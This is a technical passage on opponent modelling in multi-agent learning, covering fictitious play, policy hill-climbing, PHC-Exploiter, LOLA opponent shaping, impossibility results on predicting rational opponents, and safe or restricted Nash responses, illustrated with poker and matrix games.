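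**Fictitious play** uses a count C(o) of how often the opponent has played each action. The agent assumes that the opponent will play o with probability C(o) / Σ C(o′), and best-responds to that. This requires knowing the payoffs. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, combined it with Q-learning for agents that don't know them. Their joint-action learner keeps a Q-value for every pair of actions and corrects it after each round:

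Q(a, o) ← Q(a, o) + α · [ r − Q(a, o) ]

It then values each of its own actions by weighting these entries with the counts:

EV(a) = Σₒ Q(a, o) · C(o) / Σ C(o′)

Claus and Boutilier compared joint-action learners with independent learners, their name for plain Q-learners that ignore the other player. In a game where both players want to coordinate, the joint-action learners did only somewhat better, because EV(a) reduces the larger table to one number per action, and an independent learner estimates roughly the same number directly. The larger table is more useful when the other player changes strategy. If the opponent switches to reply 2, a joint-action learner still has the correct payoffs for both moves, and each reply it sees updates its estimated value for both.

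Counting also has a Bayesian justification. Ganzfried and Sun consider an agent that is unsure which mixed strategy the opponent plays and starts from a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over mixed strategies that works like a set of imaginary earlier observations. Each real observation adds one to a count. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, the agent's expected payoff against its belief equals its payoff against the average strategy under that belief, which is the counts divided by their total. So fictitious play is the exact Bayesian best response for a single round if the prior is right and the opponent's mixed strategy is fixed.

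**Opponent Modelling Q**, which Uther and Veloso introduced, extends this to games with many states. The agent keeps separate counts in each state, alongside the table of Q(s, a, o) that minimax-Q uses. The update rule is also the same, except that the next state's value comes from the model:

V(s′) = max over a of Σₒ P(o | s′) · Q(s′, a, o)

In the example, this agent values the state at 332.5, while minimax-Q values it at 292. The agent then uses its higher value to compute the values of the states that lead there. If the opponent's habits change, those values are wrong too.

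The counts also help early in learning. Uther and Veloso start every entry at zero, and minimax-Q treats an untried reply as one that might hold the agent to zero. A lucky goal therefore doesn't raise a state's value until the opponent has tried every reply there and failed to stop it. Minimax-Q was of little use to Uther and Veloso until they gave each untried entry the lowest value seen for the same move. Opponent Modelling Q instead gives a reply that never occurs a weight of zero. In their soccer matches, it beat both minimax-Q and plain Q-learning.

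Uther and Veloso believe opponent modelling beat Q-learning because changes in the opponent's behaviour show up in the counts at once, without being slowed by a learning rate. But how quickly the agent adapts depends on how long it has been counting. If it has seen the example state ten times, with the opponent choosing its three replies 2, 3 and 5 times, and the opponent switches to reply 2, the agent changes moves after three more visits. After 100 visits it needs 21 more, and after 1,000 it needs 209, because old observations weigh as much as new ones. The Q-learner needs four in every case. An agent could discount its old counts, but its estimate of a fixed opponent would then be noisier.

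Over those 21 visits the agent lost about 2,980 points relative to the game value, almost exactly what it had gained over the minimax mixture in the previous hundred. Fictitious play abandons a move only when its accumulated lead is gone. An opponent that keeps the same counts can do more damage because it knows which move is coming. It can meet the first move with reply 2 and the second with reply 1, and the agent earns 150 or 175 each time.

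**Policy hill-climbing (PHC)**, from Bowling and Veloso, keeps the ordinary Q-learning table and adds a mixed strategy π(s, ·). After each update, the agent moves a little probability towards the action that currently has the highest Q-value:

π(s, a) ← π(s, a) + δ if a has the highest Q-value in s

π(s, a) ← π(s, a) − δ / (|A| − 1) otherwise

Here |A| is the number of actions, and the agent trims the result to keep each probability between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, PHC is the same as Q-learning. With δ = 0.01 and an even start, the agent in the example needs 50 visits before it always plays the first move. If the opponent then switches to reply 2, the agent needs about as long to get back to an even mixture. PHC is slower than plain Q-learning both to exploit a habit and to drop a move that has stopped working, though an agent that has been counting for 1,000 visits takes even longer to change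 moves.

PHC doesn't need to see the opponent's actions. It is rational because, against a fixed opponent, its Q-values become correct and its strategy moves to the best action. Like fictitious play, it may not converge against another learner.

### When the model can be trusted

Playing a best response to a model of the opponent is sound if the opponent is fixed or changes slowly, the model class can represent the opponent, and the agent has enough data.

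No fixed mixture describes the opponent that always plays whatever beats the agent's previous action. A fictitious player that repeats paper sees scissors every round and eventually switches to rock. It wins that round, then sees paper every round until it switches again, so it loses every round in which it repeats its action. A model that included the agent's last action would predict the opponent perfectly.

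Hidden information causes a subtler problem for *Student of Games* and other poker-playing systems, because an opponent's bet depends on cards that the agent may never see. Ganzfried and Sun use a small game in which the agent always holds a queen and the opponent is equally likely to get a king or a jack. The opponent bets $10 or $1. If the agent folds, it loses $1. If it calls, the higher card wins the bet plus $1.

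Suppose the opponent makes the big bet half the time. If it bets big with every king and no jack, calling loses $11 and the agent should fold. If it bets big with half its kings and half its jacks, calling breaks even and the agent should call. An agent that never sees the card can't tell which of its counts to increase, so it can't distinguish the two strategies however many hands it plays. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) argues that existing methods fail to model even fixed opponents accurately in small two-player games of this sort. When the agent can see everything, its counts converge to the opponent's true mixture by the law of large numbers.

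Ganzfried and Sun give a simple bound that can be used to estimate how much data the model needs. If every probability in the model is within δ of the truth, then any strategy's real payoff is within M · N · δ of the predicted one, where M is the largest payoff in absolute value and N is the number of actions. In the example state, M is 500 and N is 3. To get the prediction within 30 points, each probability must be accurate to 0.02, which takes around 2,500 visits for a reply that occurs half the time. The bound is conservative, and about 60 visits are enough to establish that the first move is better than the second, at the usual two standard errors.

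Even sixty visits to one state can require a very long match. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, studied Leduc hold'em, a small poker game played with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one card, and the players bet before and after a shared card appears. Some of the opponents strayed slightly from equilibrium in many situations at once. The statistical test needed about a thousand observations to distinguish an action frequency of 0.28 from the equilibrium's 0.10, but a match of 800 hands supplied only tens of observations for each type of situation.

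The agent also needs enough data, from a wide enough range of situations. Johanson and Bowling modelled Orange, an aggressive program that plays close to equilibrium. A million games of Orange against itself were useless, because Orange never enters some situations when it plays itself. The model filled these gaps with a default assumption that Orange always calls. A million games against a program that never folds worked much better, since they forced Orange into many more situations. With fewer than 100,000 such games, the counter-strategies that relied more heavily on the model did worse against the real Orange and were also more exploitable.

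An accurate model can go out of date. Ganzfried and Sun point out that an opponent may improve, adapt to the agent, or set a trap by playing very cautiously at first. The trap may also be unplanned, because a run of bad cards can make any player look cautious, and a player who notices this can take advantage of it. Li and Huang tested an opponent that showed an obvious weakness and then switched to the best response to whatever the agent was playing. Against this opponent, an exploiter with no limit on its risk lost 1.25 chips per hand on average, and over 3 chips on some hands.

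### From estimation error to exploitability

Small errors in the model can make the agent very exploitable. Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, and 30 rounds happen to contain 11 rocks, 10 papers and 9 scissors. The model predicts that paper will earn 2/30 of a point per round, so the agent always plays paper. The agent loses nothing on average against the actual opponent, since every strategy has an expected score of 0 against an even mixture. But a difference of two rounds between rock and scissors has raised the agent's exploitability from 0 to 1, the maximum.

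A best response can be an extreme strategy even when there is only a slight reason to deviate from equilibrium. Li and Huang computed the exact best response to each of 24 flawed Leduc opponents. On average, these responses won 1.169 chips per hand more than equilibrium play, but the worst of them was exploitable for 6.11 chips per hand, close to the maximum possible in that game. In a separate comparison of a few opponents, the most exploitable best response, at 3.01, was the one to the least exploitable opponent.

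Johanson and colleagues show what this means when the opponent turns out to be someone else. They watched seven Texas hold'em programs play up to five million hands each, built a model of each program from the frequencies of its actions, and computed a best response to each model. To make this manageable they grouped similar hands together. They then ran every response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program. Winnings are in thousandths of a small bet per hand:

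| Target program | Best response's winnings from the target | Near-equilibrium program's winnings from the target | Best response's average against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 36 | −129 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 123 | −14 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 93 | −142 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 41 | −148 |
| S1239 | 106 | 70 | 3 |
| S1399 | 118 | 68 | −11 |
| S2298 | 33 | 17 | 2 |

Each response won more from its target than the near-equilibrium program did. But against the whole field, the near-equilibrium program averaged 56 and did not lose to any opponent, while five of the seven responses lost money. In the most striking case, the response to A60 won 2,170 from its target but lost an average of 472 to the other seven opponents.

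Even a slight mismatch between the modelled and actual opponent reduced winnings considerably. S1239 and S1399 come from the same method and differ only in how long it ran. The response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, about 30% less than the response designed for S1239. Johanson and colleagues then proposed restricted responses, which win slightly less but are much less exploitable.

### Neural opponent models

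Counts need a separate entry for each situation, so they don't scale to large games. Neural networks can generalise from one situation to similar ones. DRON, an early system by He and colleagues, adds a second network to a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network in place of the Q-table. The second network takes as input features of the opponent's past behaviour, such as how often it approaches the agent or takes the ball. In one version, several sub-networks each predict Q-values, and the opponent's features determine how much weight each prediction gets.

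He and colleagues tested DRON in soccer on a 6 × 9 grid. The scripted opponent chose at random before each game whether to attack or defend. An agent trained only against the defender averaged 0.504 net goals a game against it, but −0.272 against the attacker. A plain deep Q-network trained against both averaged 0.811 against the attacker and 0.498 against the defender. The version of DRON with several sub-networks averaged 0.870 against the attacker and 0.486 against the defender. The gain is modest, and the opponent never switched modes during a game.

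More recent systems use transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to read the history of a match. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) gives its network every action and revealed card from past hands against the same opponent. The system trained against earlier versions of itself and a set of hand-made weak players. In Leduc hold'em it won 1.10 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hand from those players, but the same network won only 0.54 when the past hands were hidden. Against weak players it hadn't trained on, the figures were 1.16 and 0.52, so about half of its winnings came from the history. The weak players all follow fixed rules, and although one alternates between two styles every 50 hands, none reacts to the agent.

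StratFormer, which Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, presented in April 2026, has a model of the opponent built in. At every decision, its own or the opponent's, the network receives the visible cards, the bets and the rates at which this opponent folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation. One output predicts the opponent's next action and another gives the agent's own strategy. Training has two phases:

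1. The agent plays the equilibrium strategy, with occasional random actions, and learns only to predict the opponent.
2. The agent plays its own strategy, and training pulls that strategy towards a blend of the equilibrium and the best response to the current opponent.

The weight on the equilibrium in the second phase depends on the opponent's exploitability ε, in big blinds per hand:

λ = 0.35 · max(0, 1 − ε / 0.40)

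Against an opponent with ε of 0.40 or more, the target is the pure best response. Against an equilibrium player, the equilibrium gets a weight of 0.35. Caen and colleagues trained the agent on 50 opponents, made by shifting the equilibrium's probabilities in various directions. They then tested it in Leduc hold'em against 12 new opponents, with six playing styles at two strengths each, and compared it with an equilibrium player on identical deals.

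StratFormer won 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium player on average. Most of this came from one extremely aggressive opponent (ε = 1.26), against which it gained 0.821. The average gain over the other eleven was only 0.041. It did worse than the equilibrium player against all three of the least exploitable opponents, and the largest loss, 0.171, was to one that called slightly too often. Correctly predicting an opponent's actions does not guarantee a good response to them, and Caen and colleagues suspect that StratFormer bluffed too much against a player who rarely folds.

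Against an equilibrium player, StratFormer did 0.050 worse than the equilibrium strategy. Caen and colleagues take this as evidence that it stays close to safe play, but the evidence is weak because an equilibrium opponent doesn't adapt to exploit mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays paper still breaks even against an equilibrium opponent. Measuring safety would require training or computing a best response to StratFormer, and Caen and colleagues do not report its exploitability. *AlphaExploitem*'s near-zero result against an equilibrium player has the same limitation.

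Language models can also serve as opponent models. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) adapts smooth fictitious play, which randomises its replies, to repeated negotiation. It uses a language model to simulate the opponent from the record of earlier negotiations, instead of counting past actions. Like the counts, the simulation captures the opponent's average behaviour over time. The method needs no further training between rounds.

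Besides helping an agent exploit its opponent, a model can make training more stable. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, had two players compete for food on a grid where each sees only its surroundings. Their agent uses a transformer to predict where the opponent is heading. A standard deep Q-network without the model sometimes failed to learn properly, but the agent with the model never failed in this way. When they blanked out the predictions after training, the agent kept part of its advantage, so some of the benefit came from more stable training.

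The advantage carried over to a new opponent that was also looking for food. It disappeared against an adversary that could see the whole map and chased the agent, at least where both versions had trained well. Predicting this adversary's destination did not help, because its destination was the agent's own position.

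## Anticipating how the opponent learns

An opponent model estimates what the opponent is doing now. If the opponent is itself a learner, the agent can also model its learning rule, predict how its strategy will change, and choose actions partly for what they teach it. Powers and Shoham's *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* illustrates this with a small game. The agent chooses up or down, and the opponent chooses left or right. Down always earns the agent one point more than up (2 instead of 1 against left, and 4 instead of 3 against right). But the opponent does better with left when the agent plays down, and with right when the agent plays up. If the agent always plays down, a learning opponent learns to play left and the agent earns 2 a round. If the agent always plays up, the opponent learns to play right and the agent earns 3.

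That game is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the agent gains nothing by teaching the opponent to respond to a fixed strategy, because the agent earns at most the game value against a best response. To earn more, it has to change its strategy before the opponent learns the best response to it.

### PHC-Exploiter

Chang and Kaelbling's *Playing is believing* introduces PHC-Exploiter, a learner that anticipates how an opponent using policy hill-climbing (PHC) will learn. PHC shifts a little probability each round towards the action with the highest Q-value. The paper's main example is matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails. The agent wins a point if the pennies differ and loses one if they match. The game value is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to play heads with probability 1/2.

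Suppose the agent always plays heads and the opponent always plays tails. The agent wins every round, and the opponent slowly learns to play heads. The agent keeps playing heads until the opponent mixes evenly and the agent's expected profit falls to zero. The agent then shifts towards tails at the same speed as the opponent shifts towards heads. It loses on average during this shift, but it still plays heads more often than tails, so the opponent keeps learning to play heads. By the time the agent mixes evenly, the opponent always plays heads. The agent now switches to always playing tails and wins every round again, and the cycle repeats with heads and tails swapped.

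If the agent plays heads with probability x and the opponent plays heads with probability y, the agent's average payoff is −(2x − 1)(2y − 1). Let one unit of time be 1/δ rounds, where δ is the opponent's step size, so the opponent takes one unit of time to move a probability from 0 to 1.

- On a winning stretch, x stays at 1 while y rises from 0 to 1/2. The payoff at time t is 1 − 2t, which adds up to +1/4 over half a unit.
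- On a losing stretch, x = 1 − t and y = 1/2 + t. The payoff is −(1 − 2t) · 2t = 4t² − 2t, which adds up to 1/6 − 1/4 = −1/12.

A full cycle has two stretches of each kind, so the agent earns 2 × (1/4 − 1/12) = 1/3 over two units of time, an average of 1/6 per round. If δ is 0.0001, a cycle takes 20,000 rounds and the agent earns about 3,300 points.

The losing stretch draws the opponent away from the even mixture. If the agent switched to tails as soon as the opponent passed that mixture, the opponent would turn back before straying far enough to be worth exploiting. The ceiling of 1/6 applies only to this particular cycle. In the same idealised model, an agent could play heads just over half the time during the losing stretch, lose almost nothing, and earn nearly 1/4 per round. However, a real PHC opponent learns from noisy wins and losses, so such a slight bias toward heads might not steer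 it reliably.

Chang and Kaelbling's proof assumes a PHC opponent whose strategy and step size the agent knows in every round. Without that knowledge, the agent estimates both from the opponent's actions. It estimates the strategy from the frequency of each action over the last w rounds, and the step size by dividing the change in that estimate since w rounds earlier by w. If the opponent played heads 20% of the time in one window of 5,000 rounds and 70% in the next, its estimated step size is 0.5 / 5,000 = 0.0001. The agent uses this as its own step size when it is losing. When it is winning, meaning that its strategy seems to earn more against this opponent than the equilibrium strategy would, it always plays its highest-valued action.

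With a window of 5,000 rounds, PHC-Exploiter earned 0.08 per round against WoLF-PHC, a variant of PHC whose step size depends on whether it is winning. This is about half the ceiling, a shortfall Chang and Kaelbling attribute to having to estimate the opponent's parameters. Action frequencies over 5,000 rounds describe the opponent as it was about 2,500 rounds ago, and a shorter window would give more current but noisier estimates. Against a multiplicative-weights learner, whose total payoff never falls far below that of its best fixed action in hindsight, they report only that PHC-Exploiter earned at least the equilibrium payoff.

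### Bully and Godfather

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, had earlier described best-responding learners as followers and designed two strategies to lead them.

Bully computes the opponent's best reply to each of its own actions, then always plays the action whose reply gives Bully the highest payoff. In the game of chicken, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3.5 and the other gets 1.5. Bully always defects, and a Q-learner learns to cooperate in response. Bully averaged 3.375 against a Q-learner, and the learner's random exploration accounts for nearly all of the shortfall from 3.5. Two Q-learners averaged about 2.45 against each other. Two Bullies would both defect and get 1 each.

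Godfather looks for a pair of actions that gives each player more than its security level, the average payoff it can guarantee itself. It plays its half of the pair as long as the opponent plays the other half. If the opponent deviates, Godfather holds the opponent to its security level until the opponent plays its half again. In the prisoner's dilemma this is tit-for-tat. Mutual cooperation there gives each player 3, and Godfather averaged 2.947 against a Q-learner that could remember its own last action. It averaged 1.383 against a Q-learner without memory, which couldn't connect the punishment with its own defection.

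Neither Bully nor Godfather helps in a zero-sum game. Littman and Stone note that Bully is then essentially a minimax strategy restricted to single actions. In matching pennies, it therefore shows the same side every round, and a learning opponent soon beats it nearly every time. Godfather needs a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels. No such pair exists, because the two security levels add up to zero and so do the payoffs for any pair of actions.

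### Three criteria and opponents with bounded memory

PHC-Exploiter's proof covers only opponents that use PHC. What should an agent promise against everyone else? Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed three criteria for repeated games with known payoffs:

- **Targeted optimality:** against any opponent in a chosen target class, the agent's average payoff is within ε of what the best response to that opponent would earn.
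- **Compatibility:** in self-play, its average payoff is within ε of the lowest payoff it gets in any Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
- **Safety:** against any opponent at all, its average payoff is within ε of its security level.

The agent must meet each criterion with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes of the game and the size of its payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, the security level and the payoff of every equilibrium both equal the game value, so safety implies compatibility. The remaining conflict is between doing well against a target class of opponents and staying safe against other opponents.

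Their first algorithm, MetaStrategy, targets only opponents with a fixed mixed strategy. The next, Manipulator, targets opponents with bounded memory, whose actions depend only on the last k rounds. This class includes tit-for-tat and an opponent that always plays whatever beats the agent's previous action.

Manipulator begins with an exploration phase in which it plays every action with some probability and counts the opponent's replies after each possible history of length k. During this phase it also tries out a version of Godfather that uses mixed strategies. It then settles on one of three strategies:

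1. If the opponent's play is consistent with bounded memory, the agent plays the repeating sequence of actions that the counts predict will earn the most.
2. Otherwise, if the opponent has accepted Godfather's offer, the agent continues with Godfather.
3. If neither is true, it best-responds to the opponent's past play, much like fictitious play.

Whichever it chooses, it goes back to its minimax strategy whenever its average payoff drops below the security level.

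Powers and Shoham prove that Manipulator meets all three criteria against opponents with memory k, after a training period that depends on |A|ᵏ / λ. Here λ is the smallest probability the opponent gives to any action, or 1 if the opponent reacts only to the agent's actions and not to the opponent's own. The exponential dependence on k is a serious limitation, since two rounds of rock-paper-scissors can go 81 ways and five rounds can go 59,049 ways.

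Manipulator played matches of 200,000 rounds in a large collection of games, against learners that included Q-learning, WoLF-PHC and smooth fictitious play. It did best or close to best in nearly every game, and had the highest payoff of all the algorithms in self-play. But it did much worse in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. Godfather has no deal to offer in those games that would benefit both players, and modeling an opponent as having fixed rules and a short memory doesn't particularly help against one that keeps learning.

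A simpler method worked better there. Powers and Shoham gave an ordinary Q-learner the recent history of play as its state, and it learned to exploit several of the other learners. Its average payoff in zero-sum games was higher than that of any other algorithm they had tried. However, it did worse than Manipulator in games that were not zero-sum, and it has no safety guarantee.

### When exploring destroys the option

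An example from Powers and Shoham shows why Manipulator's guarantee needs the condition on λ. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the opponent either always cooperates or plays the grim strategy, which cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects forever. The best response is to defect every round against the first opponent, which earns 4 points a round, and to cooperate every round against the second, which earns 3. The agent can tell the two apart only by defecting, and if the opponent is grim, the agent can then get at most 1 point a round for the rest of the game, so no learner can achieve the best response against both.

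Powers and Shoham offer two remedies. The first restricts the class of opponents to those that react only to the agent's actions, or that play every action with positive probability after every history, so that no punishment lasts forever. The second lowers the target to the highest average payoff still available after an arbitrary opening sequence of moves. An agent that has already triggered the grim strategy then meets the target by earning 1.

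Zero-sum games contain milder versions of the trap. For example, an opponent in rock-paper-scissors might play rock every round until it sees scissors, and then play each action a third of the time forever. An agent that tries every action to see how the opponent reacts permanently loses the chance to win a point every round with paper. The trap is milder because the agent can still earn the game value by playing its equilibrium strategy.

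### Shaping the opponent's next step

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a more general way to influence a learner, known as LOLA. It applies to players that learn by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly adjusting the parameters of their strategy in the direction that raises their payoff fastest. If the agent has parameters θ¹ and the opponent θ², a naive learner improves V¹(θ¹, θ²), its payoff against the opponent as it is now. A LOLA agent instead improves V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η · ∂V²/∂θ² is the step it expects a naive opponent to take next. This step depends on the agent's own parameters, so its update gets an extra term:

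change in θ¹ = δ · [ ∂V¹/∂θ¹ + η · (∂V¹/∂θ²) · (∂²V²/∂θ¹∂θ²) ]

Here δ is the agent's step size and η is the step size it assumes for the opponent. The extra term measures how the agent's parameters change what the opponent learns, and how much that change affects the agent's return.

Matching pennies shows what the term does. Let u be the agent's lean towards heads, from −1 for always tails to 1 for always heads, and let v be the opponent's. The agent's payoff is −uv and the opponent's is uv, so the bracket becomes −v − ηu. The naive part, −v, moves the agent away from the side the opponent favours. The −ηu moves the agent back towards an even mixture, because the opponent will learn to exploit any lean. If the agent plays heads 60% of the time and the opponent is evenly mixed, a naive agent does not change, but a LOLA agent already moves back towards 50%.

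This is enough to change the outcome of self-play. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) shows that two naive learners in a game of this form move away from the equilibrium at every step. With a step size of 0.1, the square of their distance from it grows by 1% per step. For two LOLA agents with both step sizes at 0.1, the same calculation shows that the squared distance shrinks by about 1% per step, since it is multiplied by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901.

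The experiments in the 2017 paper are consistent with this. Players could condition their actions on the previous round, and each pairing trained 50 times. With exact gradients, LOLA agents ended up playing the equilibrium strategy 98.8% of the time and naive learners 0%. In a tournament against Q-learning, PHC and other algorithms, LOLA came first in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but only near the middle in matching pennies, probably because the extra term in the formula draws the agent towards a strategy that earns the game value against every opponent. Anticipating the opponent made LOLA stable in matching pennies, whereas PHC-Exploiter used anticipation to win more than it lost.

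LOLA also requires access to the opponent's parameters. In a game where two agents collect coloured coins, and an agent loses two points when the other takes a coin of its colour, pairs of LOLA agents with this access took their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate each other's parameters from observed play.

### Stability and the regress

Letcher and colleagues found that LOLA agents can move away from an equilibrium they have already reached. In their tandem game, two riders facing opposite ways push on their pedals with forces x and y. The bicycle moves smoothly if the forces nearly cancel, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. The riders try to minimise the losses (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, respectively. Every point where x + y = 1 is a stable fixed point, meaning roughly that the gradient of each rider's own loss is zero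 there and small disturbances don't grow.

At such a point, each LOLA agent predicts that if it pushes harder, the other will learn to ease off, so both push harder. With a step size of 0.1 they settle where x + y is about 1.33, and if they share the force equally, each has a loss of 0.44 instead of 0. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant. Their fix, Stable Opponent Shaping, gives LOLA's shaping term less weight near a fixed point and when the term conflicts with LookAhead, a more cautious update that predicts the opponent's next step without trying to influence it. They prove that Stable Opponent Shaping and LookAhead both converge to a stable fixed point when started near it, if the step size is small enough, the losses are smooth, and the game's matrix of second derivatives is invertible at that point.

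The tandem problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games. The shaping term is proportional to the effect of the opponent's parameters on the agent's payoff. At a fixed point, those parameters have no first-order effect on the opponent's payoff, so they have none on the agent's payoff, which is the negative of the opponent's. The shaping term is therefore zero, and LOLA agents that reach the fixed point stay there.

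Each LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false if the opponent also uses LOLA. An agent could instead assume a LOLA opponent, but that assumption is false if the opponent does the same. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher et al., 2022) measured, at increasing levels of this reasoning, the mismatch between the update each agent expects from the other and the other's actual update. In matching pennies with an assumed step size of 1, the mismatch was already tiny for LOLA and fell by a factor of about 2,000 by the fourth level. With a step size of 10, it grew from 0.06 to 6.56. Adding levels therefore reduces the mismatch only if each player expects the other to take small steps.

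COLA, proposed by Willi and colleagues, trains neural networks to find a pair of mutually consistent update rules, which avoids working through successively higher orders of LOLA. It requires access to the opponent's payoff function, parameters and gradients. Researchers had suspected that LOLA leaves stable fixed points because of its false assumption about how the opponent learns, but Willi and colleagues proved that even mutually consistent update rules can leave them.

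A higher level may not earn more, either. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a second-order LOLA agent averaged −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 an ordinary LOLA agent earned against a copy of itself. The 2017 paper left open whether an opponent using a wider, gradient-free search could exploit LOLA.

More recent methods look further ahead than LOLA, which accounts only for the immediate effect on the opponent's update and relies on noisy estimates of higher derivatives, according to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). Model-free opponent shaping, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a game in its own right and learns by trial and error how to influence it. The agent can accept losses now for a later gain, as PHC-Exploiter does with its decoy. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent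 Shaping* (2026) uses Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that works with more than two agents and with hidden information.

### Why no agent can predict every opponent

All these methods rely on guessing correctly what kind of learner the opponent is. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) gives a short argument that some such guess is unavoidable. Suppose the opponent has two actions. For any rule that forecasts the opponent's next action from the history of play, some opponent can run the same rule and always play the action with the lower forecast probability. In every round, the forecast then gives the action played a probability of at most one half.

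So an agent can predict only some opponents. Could two agents at least predict each other, if both choose best responses to reasonable beliefs? Nachbar's theorem concerns two players who repeat a game forever, know its payoffs and discount the future. Each player has a set of "conventional" strategies, those that both players treat as natural candidates. The theorem requires that:

- neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as every alternative whatever the other player does;
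- the players are impatient enough, although in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and Battle of the Sexes any degree of patience will do;
- the conventional sets are neutral. They don't depend on the payoffs, they treat players and actions alike, and they include trivial variants of their members. They don't shrink when a player gets more actions, and for every randomised strategy they include a pure one that it could produce.

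Under these conditions, no beliefs let both players learn to predict all conventional play and also find a best response among the conventional strategies.

Nachbar's example is matching pennies with three conventional strategies: always heads, always tails, and an even mixture. A player who thinks all three are possible should watch the opponent's first action and then play whatever beats it. This strategy is not one of the three. If both players follow it, each repeats a single action from the second round on, and one of them loses every round. The loser has seen its opponent switch once, so it concludes that the opponent is mixing evenly. Both actions then look equally good to the loser, so it has no reason to change.

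Nachbar points out that the theorem shows only that failure is possible, not how likely it is. He generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that the players need to be able to predict only optimal play, not every strategy in the set. Under this weaker requirement, Bayesian learners can reach equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

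Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, make no assumptions about the players' beliefs. They imagine matching pennies played for prizes such as ice cream and milkshakes, so neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome. Suppose the players care only about the current round. If one is sure to play heads, an opponent who predicts this will also respond with a definite action, and no pair of definite actions is stable. At least one player must therefore randomise. But a rational player randomises only if, given its forecast, both actions are worth exactly the same to it. The player's forecast can take only finitely many values by any given round, so if its tastes are drawn from a continuous range, the chance of an exact tie is zero.

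Their theorem extends this to players who care about the future. Its conditions are:

- the underlying game is a finite two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the actions;
- before play begins, a small random amount, drawn independently from a continuous distribution, changes each payoff, and each player sees only its own payoffs;
- the players are perfectly rational, discount the future at any rate, and learn only from observed actions.

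If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, and that play never comes close to Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict the other if the average squared error of the player's forecasts goes to zero.

The result depends on exact rationality, so it doesn't cover players who choose the better action only most of the time. Foster and Young note that it also doesn't rule out long-run regularities, such as the converging frequencies of fictitious play. If both players know that the payoffs are exactly zero-sum, they can avoid the problem by playing their equilibrium strategies, since each can then predict the other's probabilities correctly.

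## Exploiting a weak opponent within a limit on loss

Predicting how an opponent plays or learns helps only when the prediction is right. To guard against a wrong prediction, an agent can set a limit on its loss beforehand and exploit the opponent only within that limit. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) calls a strategy ε-safe if it earns at least the game value minus ε against every opponent, which means its exploitability is at most ε. The agent then plays the ε-safe best response, which is the ε-safe strategy that earns the most against its model of the opponent.

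Against the opponent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, a strategy earns a quarter of the gap between its probability of paper and its probability of scissors. For ε up to 1/3, the best the agent can do is start from one third each and move ε from scissors to paper. This earns ε/2 a round, and it loses ε a round if the opponent switches to always playing paper or always playing scissors. At ε = 1/3 the agent plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, and earns 1/6. Beyond that, it can only add paper by playing less rock, which earns a quarter as much extra profit for the same extra risk. Always playing paper earns 1/4 but risks losing 1 a round, so the strategy at ε = 1/3 earns two thirds of that profit with a third of the risk.

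A cruder compromise is to toss a biased coin before each round to choose between the best response and the equilibrium strategy. Johanson and Bowling use this as a baseline. If the coin picks always-paper a third of the time, the agent again risks 1/3 but earns only 1/12. It earns less for the same risk because it still sometimes plays scissors, the worst action against this opponent.

### Restricted Nash response

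McCracken and Bowling could search the ε-safe strategies directly only in a game as small as rock-paper-scissors. Johanson and colleagues found a way to do it in poker by changing the game. They imagine an agent that has modelled a program and must face a new version of it. The agent guesses that the new version will play 75% of hands as before, and knows nothing about how it will play the other 25%.

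This guess defines a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play however it likes. The agent can't see which case it is in. Its equilibrium strategy in this game is the restricted Nash response. This is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p = 0 and a best response to the model when p = 1.

For rock-paper-scissors with p = 0.75, the agent's average is 0.75 times its payoff against the rock-lover plus 0.25 times its worst-case payoff:

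| Agent's strategy | Against the rock-lover | Worst case | Average at p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | +0.167 | −0.333 | +0.042 |
| Coin toss (always-paper 1/3 of the time) | +0.083 | −0.333 | −0.021 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 | −0.063 |

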